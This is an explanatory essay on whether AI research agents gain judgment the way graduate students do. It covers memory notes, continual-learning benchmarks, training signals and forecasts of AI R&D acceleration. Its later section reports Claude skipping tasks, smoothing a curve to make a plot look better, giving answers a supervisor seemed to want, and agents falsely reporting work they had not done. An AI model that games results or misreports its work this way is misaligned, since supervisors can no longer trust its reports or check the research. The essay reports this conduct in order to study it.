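An agent can improve without any change to its weights by saving lessons in files and reading them in later sessions. A developer can also train the model further, which changes the weights. A student does something like both at once, keeping a notebook while getting better at spotting faulty data. The laboratory using an agent controls its notes, but the developer usually controls its weights.

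### How an agent learns from its notes

Suppose the agent in the invented project on school mathematics problems reports a score of 62%, and the supervisor finds copies of the test problems in the training data. This correction will help with the next project only if the agent writes a useful lesson, the harness puts that lesson in the context at the right moment, and the agent acts on it.

Useful lessons are hard to write because they must be specific enough to act on and general enough to apply to other projects. "Before reporting a score, search the training data for copies of the test problems" would help, but "remove problem 114" applies to only one project, and "be careful with data" doesn't tell the agent what to do. *Memory as Belief* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to write such lessons. The model reads several attempts at the same problem, labeled as successes or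 failures, and extracts concrete checks or actions without one-off names and numbers. If every attempt failed, it may record only a warning or a check, because it has no evidence of what would have worked.

A lesson can sound sensible and still do harm, but many agents simply summarize each finished task and add the summary to their memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares an agent's performance on a set of other cases with and without a new lesson, and finds that this test can expose harmful lessons before the agent saves them. Some become useful again when limited to a narrower range of situations. The rule about always starting small, which suited only one of two similar cases in Sun and colleagues' test, would need to be narrowed in this way.

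Wrong lessons can also spread. An agent that follows one may repeat the original error and then write a new lesson based on the result. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) studies this loop and proposes that the agent work out general lessons from its past experience when it needs them, rather than storing them in memory. This raised the overall success rate on new tasks.

As notes accumulate, some go out of date or contradict others, and the collection becomes hard for people to check. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) therefore stores experience partly as code that the agent can run. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) instead merges notes, describing a system at IBM that writes one to three short lessons after each task and combines them into guidelines. With all 191 guidelines in its context, the model DeepSeek-V3.2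 completed 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark that uses simulated everyday apps. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, and strong models kept improving as the list grew. The system targets procedural errors, such as reading only part of a long list of results, which a new employee would also learn to avoid in the first few weeks.

Agents may not act on a correct note even when it is in their context. In pilot tests for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the right fact but failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the memory system. Those tests used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, so current agents may do better. Schwartz's trouble with his file of standing instructions suggests that larger models have this problem too.

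### Patel's saxophone lesson

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that notes are a poor substitute for learning on the job. He drew on his experience using language models for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models' first attempts were passable, but he could not coach them as he would an employee. He thought people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up many small improvements with practice.

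Patel compared the situation to a saxophone lesson. A child learns by playing a note, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sent each pupil away after the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next, who had never held a saxophone. No pupil would learn to play from those instructions, however carefully the teacher revised them.

Tao had already pointed out that students learn from failure in a way that models do not. Patel noticed that a model helping him write an essay improved after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. A written summary could preserve some of it, but he expected summaries to be unreliable except in programming, where most of what matters is already text.

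The argument is strongest for skills that people cannot put into words, like judging the right amount of grease on a sapphire crystal. Much of research judgment is easier to write down. A sentence is enough to tell an agent to look for leaked test problems, although it may not convey why one research question is more interesting than another. Unlike the beginners they are compared to, models also start with a great deal of skill and may need only a reminder. An agent can also reread the full record of its earlier work instead of a summary. Researchers can measure whether these advantages make up for fixed weights.

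### How much do agents improve with use?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents sequences of related problems from six areas, including sales forecasting, poker and disease outbreaks. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers what the labels mean should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so the agent must also notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

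Each system works through the same problems with and without its earlier experience. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the experience produced:

*gain* = (average score with experience − average score without it) ÷ (best possible score − average score without it)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, when it could reread everything that had happened so far.

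Three of the models also attempted the problems with a notepad, which they updated themselves, in place of the full history.

| Model | Gain with the full history | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Two of the three models did better with the full history, which fits Patel's suspicion that summaries lose something. Gemini's difference is so small that it could be due to chance. More elaborate memory systems did not solve the problem. One that constantly revised a playbook gained 8.6% and cost the most to run.

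Agents learned most in sales forecasting and in mapping which radio channels were in use, where earlier observations carry over fairly directly. They learned least from a series of disease studies, which was probably the sequence most like scientific research. In it, they had to find patterns that held across studies despite misleading correlations in each. Experts had confirmed that these patterns were learnable, but no system found them. Agents in several areas also kept wrong early conclusions after feedback had contradicted them.

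The sequences contain only tens of problems, and the models date from early 2026 or before. Each system's gain is measured relative to its own score without experience, so the results do not show how quickly a new employee would have learned.

The source of a lesson seems to matter too. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent based on Mistral Large passed about 6% of attempts at 97 tasks without memory, about 10% with notes from its own experience, and about 17% with instruction. A supervisor may therefore help an agent more by explaining what to do than by leaving it to draw its own conclusions, as is often true with students.

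*Continual Learning Exam* uses professional assignments from 89 occupations, arranged in sequences of five called ladders. In one ladder, an engineer maintaining an old computer chip first lists the relevant bug fixes, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapt a fix, check its security and write a warning for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's result by 5.3 points. This gain does not isolate the benefit of memory, because agents kept their notes with or without the feedback and second attempt, and a second attempt helps even without memory.

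The benchmark also ranks ways of learning in five tiers, by how much the agent decides for itself. At the first and lowest tier, fixed rules govern what the agent saves and reuses. At the second, the agent decides what to learn. At the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a problem someone else has supplied, and at the fifth, the level supervisors normally hope their students will reach, it also chooses the research problems. *Continual Learning Exam* places the memory features of today's agents at the first tier, with early signs of the second.

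### Learning from records of past experiments

Notes can already improve a model's ability to predict experiment results, a skill close to research taste. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of AI experiments that together used about 172,000 hours on specialized chips. Each record describes a starting point, a change and the measured result. A model read some of the records and then predicted the results of changes it had not seen.

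Wang and colleagues measured how well the predicted order of the results matched the real order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In five experimental setups, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setup. In a separate comparison, records from other setups raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. Testing the development claim means looking for this kind of carry-over, although the setups were similar, since all of them involved training small language models.

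In one setup, records improved the model's score far more than extra reasoning did. Increasing reasoning from the lowest level to the highest raised the score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89. Of 13 models, the weakest with records outperformed the strongest without them. Better predictions also led to better choices. When an agent could run only 24 experiments, records from the same setup increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and records from elsewhere by 11.6%.

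Wang and colleagues supplied only changes and measured results. The project records that lowered models' scores in Sun and colleagues' test also contained an agent's mistaken explanations. If that explains why the two studies' results differed, a laboratory might help its agents by keeping records of what happened separate from agents' interpretations.

Measured results can still mislead a reader who ignores the circumstances that produced them. A simple statistical program made predictions from the most similar past experiments. It predicted that a variant of a training method called Muon would help a setup that already used Muon, because such variants had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant made the trained model worse. Opus 5 had predicted this almost exactly without seeing any records, presumably because it could take into account that the setup already used Muon.

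A student who had watched hundreds of experiments would probably forecast better too, but would not have to reread all the records before each decision. The agent does, though this may hardly matter because it can reread them in minutes. The larger limitation is that every experiment had a score to improve. The records helped the model predict which change would raise the score, but contained no information about whether the score was worth raising.

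### Moving lessons into the weights

Notes may suit some kinds of learning better than others. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods that revise a model's instructions with methods that change its weights. Models with revised instructions adapted quickly to each new set of tasks but did worse on later ones. Continued training with rewards was the best way to keep up with changing facts, although unreliable rewards disrupted it.

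A model's weights may not always stay fixed during use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) describes a paper from that November by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a model adjusts its own weights while running. The test was to repair a deliberately damaged version of the model, which is very different from learning a supervisor's standards. Even so, Downes thinks people may come to see the paper as a turning point. For now, improvements to an agent's weights mostly come with a new version and depend on finding a training signal for good judgment.

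### Training on which ideas worked

Published papers offer one such signal, because they often compare several methods on the same tests. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) turns these comparisons into a prediction task. A model reads a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules, and predicts which performed better on most of the tests.

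They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs. Training of this kind normally minimizes:

*loss* = −log(probability the model gives to the idea that won)

A model that gives the winner a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The complete system also searched for and summarized papers, but only those from before June 2024.

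At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs came from after that date. An answer counted only if the model gave the same one when the order of the ideas was swapped. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. Stronger models without this training, such as o3, did no better than guessing, even when they had the same earlier papers.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 researchers in language technology. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, and using only the most accurate researcher on each topic, identified afterwards, would have given 27 correct predictions. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people find these predictions hard than of how large the system's lead is.

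The hardest test used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, half of them from a language model. Researchers had carried out the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to entirely new ideas.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not make the system favor it, though the system slightly favored longer descriptions. Training GPT-4.1 on written reasoning that had led it to correct answers produced no improvement. The successful version was trained only on which idea had won, so it can pick a winner without explaining why. The nurses in Kahneman and Klein's account could not explain their correct suspicions at first either,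 but a student needs a supervisor's reasons to apply the lesson elsewhere.

Later work suggests the skill does not require a very large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models matched or beat leading general-purpose ones at a similar task, though only in language technology.

### Training on ideas that an agent carries out

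Published results leave out most failures, so a developer might prefer to try every idea and reward those that work. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) points out how much labor and computing this takes, and suggests training models to estimate an idea's value instead. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues reduced the labor by having language models write the code and run the experiments, hundreds at a time. The experiments aimed to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics and to train a small language model faster.

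They first put the results of earlier ideas in the model's context, without changing its weights. The model proposed a batch of ideas, received their scores, then combined the best ones and tried new ones. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford graduate course had reached 68.8% on the same problem with the same limit on training time. On the other problem, this method cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but human experts had cut it to 2.1.

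Si and colleagues then used the scores to change the weights of an open model, Qwen3-30B, with the usual training method for checkable rewards, which compares each idea's score with the group's average. Over 40 rounds, the average score on the mathematics problem rose from 25% to 34%, but the best score in each round did not improve. Ideas whose code failed counted as zero in the average.

This happened because the model learned to favor safe ideas. On the training-speed problem, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 in the last. The model also thought for less time before proposing an idea, probably because longer thinking tended to produce complicated ideas whose code failed.

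An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that half the ideas in a group are safe and always score 0.5. The other half are bold. One in ten of those scores 0.7, and the rest fail and score 0. The group's average is 0.285:

| Idea | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | +0.215 |
| Bold, works | 0.7 | +0.415 |
| Bold, fails | 0 | −0.285 |

Training reinforces successful bold ideas most strongly, but nine bold ideas fail for every one that succeeds. The average result of a bold idea is −0.215, so training makes bold ideas rarer even though they produce the best result. Research usually benefits more from one excellent idea than from a hundred adequate ones. A supervisor who praised students only for experiments that worked would teach them the same caution.

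The comparison does not prove that notes are better than training, because the searches used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Si and colleagues also tried rewarding variety, but saw no clear gain early on and stopped. Different rewards might still work. Their experiments show that a model's ideas can improve on average without the model becoming more likely to propose a very good one.

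### Training on citations

Neither of these signals measures whether a question was important. Citations might, since researchers tend to cite work they find useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can expect over all future years, but in practice they used the citations papers had already received. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, each with one paper cited much more than the other, and rewarded a model for picking the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

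The larger of their two main models, with 30 billion weights, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, which came after the training data, it improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics, physics and other fields, from 69.7% to 76.4% over the whole test. The main version also became better at predicting which papers reviewers at a machine-learning conference had scored higher. The models still improved by 8 to 12 points when both papers came from the same professor or covered similar topics, so they had learned more than which names and subjects are popular.

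Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. That model wrote a group of follow-up ideas for a paper, and the judge compared every pair:

*reward for an idea* = number of other ideas it beats ÷ number of other ideas in the group

Three leading language models rated the trained model's ideas above the untrained model's in 81.5% of comparisons. When the judge used in training had not itself been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to write proposals that language models rate highly, and less from the judge's training on citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so their real impact is unknown.

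*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) used a similar method on more than 100,000 computer science papers, adjusting citation counts for year of publication. It also reports ideas with higher estimated impact. Predicted citations are a weak test of a model trained to attract citations, so the study compared the new ideas with real papers on the same research goals.

### Training on researchers' corrections

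Citations add up the opinions of thousands of researchers, none of whom may have seen how a project went. A supervisor who stops an agent before it wastes a week gives a much more specific signal. Sun and colleagues suggest using their 248 pairs of rejected and corrected plans for training. The pairs fit a method called direct preference optimization, which in this case would minimize:

*loss* = −log σ(β × [log(*p*ₙ(corrected) ÷ *p*ₒ(corrected)) − log(*p*ₙ(rejected) ÷ *p*ₒ(rejected))])

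Here *p*ₙ is the probability that the model being trained would write a given plan, and *p*ₒ is the probability that the original model would. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model can move from the original. The loss falls when training makes the corrected plan more likely relative to the rejected one. Sun and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to score plans and using its scores to reward an agent for good decisions during a project.

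Sun and colleagues have not tested either proposal. In every pair, the right answer is to depart from what the agent was about to do, so a model trained on the pairs could learn to distrust any plan it has and abandon good projects along with bad ones. Training would also need cases in which the researcher looked at the plan and left it alone. As Sun and colleagues say, the proper test is whether the agent makes better decisions on new projects and needs less human help.

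Other records could supplement the corrections. The public data from *rTaste* include outcomes even for experiments that the agents ranked last. Researchers' opinions of proposals are another possible source, but in *TASTE*, showing models examples of these opinions did not reliably make them agree more with researchers. Training on a few hundred opinions might work better, or it might teach models the same shallow rules about what each person likes.

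### Comparing the signals

The available signals differ in how quickly they arrive and in what they might teach by mistake.

| Training signal | Amount used or proposed | When it arrives | What a model might wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which published idea scored higher | 6,000 pairs | When the results are published | To favor ideas that suit common tests |
| Scores of ideas that agents carry out | 128 or 256 ideas per round | Within hours | To propose safe ideas that are easy to program |
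| Citations | 720,341 pairs | Over months and years | To follow fashion |
| Researchers' corrections | 248 pairs | During the project | To abandon whatever plan it has |

A developer can train an agent on far more experience than a student can get. A researcher who finished two projects a year would need 3,000 years to see as many outcomes as there are pairs in Wen and colleagues' training set. The developer can also copy what one model learns to every user's agent, whereas each new student has to start again. Patel made this last point in his 2025 essay, and expected AI systems that could learn on the job to improve very quickly by pooling what their copies had learned.

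Training on pooled projects can supply the large amount of practice that good intuition requires, but it cannot correct flawed feedback. If the same flawed score is used to judge every project, training on a thousand projects will teach the flaw more thoroughly than training on ten. Pooled training also favors lessons that hold across many laboratories. A supervisor's explanation of why a result matters to a particular group will reach the weights only if the developer collects it, and even then it may have little influence among millions of other examples. In the meantime, the agent has to rely on its notes for that explanation.

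Importance is the hardest quality to train for because it can take so long to appear. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first. A developer who used early citations would tend to teach a model to overlook such papers. If the developer waited five years for more citations to accumulate, a model trained in 2026 would learn only from papers published by 2021, before most of the methods its users now work with existed. Some evidence suggests that outdated knowledge is a handicap. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that both its weaker reasoning and its lack of knowledge about recent research limited the improvement.

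## What the comparison predicts, and whether the predictions hold

If an agent's judgment matures the way a junior researcher's does, it should improve some time after the agent's execution does. The agent should improve partly by working on its own projects, and a supervisor's corrections should have lasting effects. Progress in one kind of judgment should bring progress in others, at roughly the pace of an early career. Feldon and colleagues found that not all students develop this way, so the fair comparison is with students who do.

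### Does judgment follow execution?

METR measures execution by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. If judgment follows execution, it should have improved somewhat over those two years.

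In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

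The result shows that large gains in execution had not carried over to work such as designing evaluations. It doesn't show that agents are worse than junior researchers, because METR's staff are a demanding audience and a first-year student might not have designed a useful evaluation either.

Models' gains in execution did carry over to choosing experiments to improve a fixed score, where models went from far behind the best experts to ahead of them in about two years. Over much the same period, models barely improved at predicting which proposals researchers prefer. So far, better execution has led to better judgment mainly where someone has supplied a goal and a way to measure it.

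Progress might still follow elsewhere, since the prediction has no deadline and so can't be proved wrong. Slow progress would also be easy to miss. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that tests of hard-to-check work have to rely on compromises such as imperfect AI judges, so most people probably judge the models by their daily experience with them. They find that a model's experiment designs and research ideas often need major changes before anyone can use them.

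### Do projects and corrections leave a mark?

Agents gain something from saved experience. For example, records of past experiments help a model predict results in a new setup. But no study has shown that agents get better at choosing the next question after working through a series of projects. Patel now expects very rapid progress, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

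An agent can stop following a correction even within one project. Physicists fix their conventions, meaning definitions and notation, at the start of a calculation, and some of Schwartz's were non-standard. He made Claude write them down, but it kept going back to the textbook versions. More than a year earlier, Tao had seen o1, another company's model, return to a failed approach after apologizing for it. A student might also slip back once or twice, but would not normally need to look up the correction in a file every time.

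Agents may improve as a group through their own work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If that work produces better models, later agents benefit from it. But they inherit better training methods rather than the lessons of any particular project, so Schwartz's two weeks of corrections would contribute almost nothing.

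### Does one kind of judgment bring others?

Different parts of judgment improve unevenly, even in people. Professors were much better than undergraduates at designing experiments, but senior academics forecast results no better than junior ones. The unevenness is greater in agents. Newer models are far better than older ones at choosing experiments, but they don't agree more with researchers about which projects matter.

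Some evidence points the other way. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rank in that order both at choosing experiments and at recognizing a researcher's correction to a plan. This is weak evidence, because three models would rank in the same order on both tests by chance one time in six. Both tests also involve decisions within a project that already has a goal, and skill at one such decision may carry over to others more easily than to choosing a project.

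### Is the pace like a career?

Schwartz estimates that models moved from first-year to second-year level in four months, between August and December 2025. At that rate, they would advance almost four more years by March 2027 and be close to the end of a PhD. He calls this a "blunt extrapolation" and isn't sure how models would get there, but suggests that experts might train them or that they might train themselves.

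The same rate implies third-year level in April 2026, fourth-year level in August and fifth-year level in December, so the forecast can already be partly tested. Schwartz's students choose their own direction from the third year on. In November 2026, the models that Epoch AI tested on its own research tasks still reused existing ideas and tended to keep their first attempt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out the same month. No single year of graduate school describes the models, because they were far beyond any doctoral student in one respect and probably behind a good third-year student in another.

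The steps may also differ in size. Coursework and a second-year project have answers that a professor can check, but from the third year on there may be no such answer. The trend so far comes entirely from the first two years of the degree, which suit models best.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar problem with METR's measure. He reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and estimated how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend measured in human hours can slow down or speed up even if the models are improving at a constant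 rate, and the same could be true of one measured in years of graduate school.

### Forecasts

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is mainly Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

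Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with the research. It saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's finding is strong evidence that agents are not progressing at a student's pace, but it covers execution much better than judgment.

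Anthropic's June 2026 essay addresses judgment more directly. It suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, just as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. These precedents are encouraging but not close, because people can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, while the value of a research question may stay unclear for years.

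The essay also says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs could produce this judgment. In one of its scenarios, more computing power and data don't produce a great researcher's judgment, and further progress requires a new idea. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. That trend is weaker evidence about taste than about programming, because taste is hard to measure. The company argues that AI would speed up research even without good taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

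Patel made a similar argument when he changed his mind in November. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which included solving in 88 hours one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

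The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want to understand their subject while AI companies mainly want whatever makes a model train better. His example is the transformer, the design behind current language models. Researchers already knew its main ingredient when it appeared in 2017, and one of Patel's friends in the field thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. A patient search through combinations of known ideas might have found it.

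The evidence on this is mixed. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, neither the models nor the experts needed an original component to do well, which supports Patel's view. But when Epoch AI asked two strong models to devise a new training method, persistent search did not make up for poor judgment, and both models fell far short of the human researchers' result.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a roughly 20% chance that runaway improvement in AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI could keep making large gains from a fixed supply of computing power, with each gain speeding up the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that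 AI research will become fully automated in 2027. He expects remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly after that.

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI agents' execution. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. The longest time horizon had then been about five hours, and the earlier trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By June, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. This is a good reason to take seriously forecasts that AI agents will soon do checkable work, but a weaker reason to expect them to develop taste soon, because the forecasts that failed were about software.

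These forecasts predict what later models will be able to do, so none of them depends on the development claim. Patel, for example, expects superhuman AI researchers soon but thinks that current agents learn poorly from their own work.

### Extending Anthropic's test of next steps

Anthropic's test of research decisions offers a trend in judgment itself. The share of its 129 cases in which the model's next step beat the researcher's rose from 51% to 64% in five months. Forecasters often extend percentages on the log-odds scale, which stops them from passing 100%:

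*log-odds* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

This gives 0.040 for 51% and 0.575 for 64%, a rise of about 0.107 a month. The log-odds of 80% are 1.386, so the time from April 2026 to 80% would be:

(1.386 − 0.575) ÷ 0.107 ≈ 7.6 months

Models would therefore reach 80% in about December 2026. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption about the rise | Months from April 2026 to 80% |
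|---|---|
| Log-odds rise at the measured rate | 8 |
| Percentage points rise at the measured rate | 6 |
| Log-odds rise at the top of the margin of error | 4 |
| Log-odds rise at the bottom of the margin of error | about 110 |

The last two rows treat the scores as separate samples of 129 cases and start from 64%. Since the models were tested on the same cases, the true margin may be narrower. Even so, two data points can't show whether progress is steady. The calculation also leaves out the test's practical ceiling, which Anthropic bases on answers from a model that had seen how each session ended.

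A score of 80% would also mean less than it seems, because the test covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour. If detours made up a fifth of all decisions and models did no better than before on the rest, a rise from 64% to 80% on the test would mean that the model had the better idea in only 32% of all decisions, up from 29%.

Newer models might also score higher partly because they write suggestions that a Claude judge finds convincing. A better test would carry out both the researcher's step and the model's, then compare the results.

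### What a supervisor can infer from an agent's behavior

Supervisors learn about students partly from how they behave. Polish, which suggests care in a student's draft, says almost nothing about an agent's.

Admitted errors are more misleading, because a student who admits one has usually begun to learn from it. Claude made many admissions to Schwartz. After conceding that it had skipped half the tasks in a stage, it tried to merge two other tasks into one until he caught it. Later, when he questioned one term in a formula, Claude agreed that it had been "just masking the problem" and promised to debug properly, but within days it was smoothing a curve to make a plot look better.

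An AI's admission of error may not be good evidence that it made one. Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude to think hard about something, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want. When asked to reconsider, the models in Sun and colleagues' test gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones, so a changed answer didn't indicate that the first was wrong.

A supervisor should therefore ask the agent for something that can be checked, such as every line of a calculation or a comparison with a known case. Schwartz also told Claude to keep checking until it found no new errors, because it tended to stop after the first one. Repeated checking works when someone can confirm each reported error. If the agent is judging which of two plans is better, asking again may only make it change its answer again.

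Handing over responsibility in steps also works differently for agents. A student who has handled small decisions well has earned some trust with larger ones, but an agent that writes excellent code may still choose a poor experiment. Trust in one model does not automatically extend to the next, so a laboratory needs to repeat its checks when a developer releases a new version. Without these checks, a supervisor who expects a student's gradual progress may also go on withholding a task that the latest model can do easily.

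Giving work to an agent also changes who learns from it. Schwartz calls routine jobs, such as fitting curves and analyzing data, one of the main ways graduate students learn, though he was relieved to hand them to Claude. He now runs four or five projects at once with AI and says he is learning a great deal every day. On those projects, the experience goes to the professor rather than to a student who might have done the routine work.

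### Other ways to describe an agent

In an interview that the UCLA Faculty Association reproduced, Tao described AI as a tool that complements people, as an alternative to comparing it to a student. He thought AI was good at turning billions of pieces of data into one answer, while people were good at "taking 10 observations and making really inspired guesses". He had just started a project to find out which of about 4,000 algebraic equations implied which others. There were about a million possible implications, most of them fairly easy, and mathematicians had studied only a few of the equations closely.

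If Tao's description is right, agents will be most useful for large collections of shallower problems, and people's strengths will remain different from theirs. The first prediction has held up well. Tao also doubted that AI would have much success with the hardest problems in mathematics, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has shown otherwise. The division of labor between Alpöge and Claude still fits his description.

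By March 2026, Tao thought AI was still slightly awkward to use in existing workflows, and expected more from new ones designed around it. In remarks published by OpenAI, he compared the situation to driving cars on roads built for horses. If he is right, a laboratory that puts an agent in a student's place without redesigning the work will miss much of what the agent could do.

An AI research agent could also be described as a skilled newcomer who remembers nothing of the previous day. Such a person would do excellent work on the first morning, need a briefing every day, and repeat old mistakes unless someone had written them down. This description fits the evidence on memory better than the student comparison does, and it suggests that better briefings would help.

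However, the PhD students and postdocs in Sun and colleagues' study were also skilled newcomers, and they chose the better plan far more often than the models did. Missing memories can't explain that gap, or why an agent falsely reports having done work earlier in the same session.

A research technician is a better comparison for agents that need someone else to choose the question. But people expect a technician's reports to be accurate, and wouldn't expect a technician to choose experiments more efficiently than experts.

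Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says agents do best on programming tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources and that don't need many new ideas. If "programming" is broadened to include mathematics, this description fits most of the successes and failures of recent agents. For example, they are better at choosing experiments to improve a score than at choosing a research question.

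The comparison is less successful at predicting exactly which tasks agents will find hard. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's benchmark tasks on a range of properties, then compared the ratings with how hard AI systems found the tasks. Simple, measurable properties described the pattern poorly. Nearly all the tasks are scored automatically, so the analysis could not fully test whether ease of checking matters. METR has also suggested that agents may do well on one of its newer benchmarks simply because AI companies already train on similar tasks.

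Greenblatt's description also predicts a different future from the student comparison. Agents would gain research judgment as developers found ways to check more of it, and years of correction by a supervisor would matter only if they helped produce such a check.
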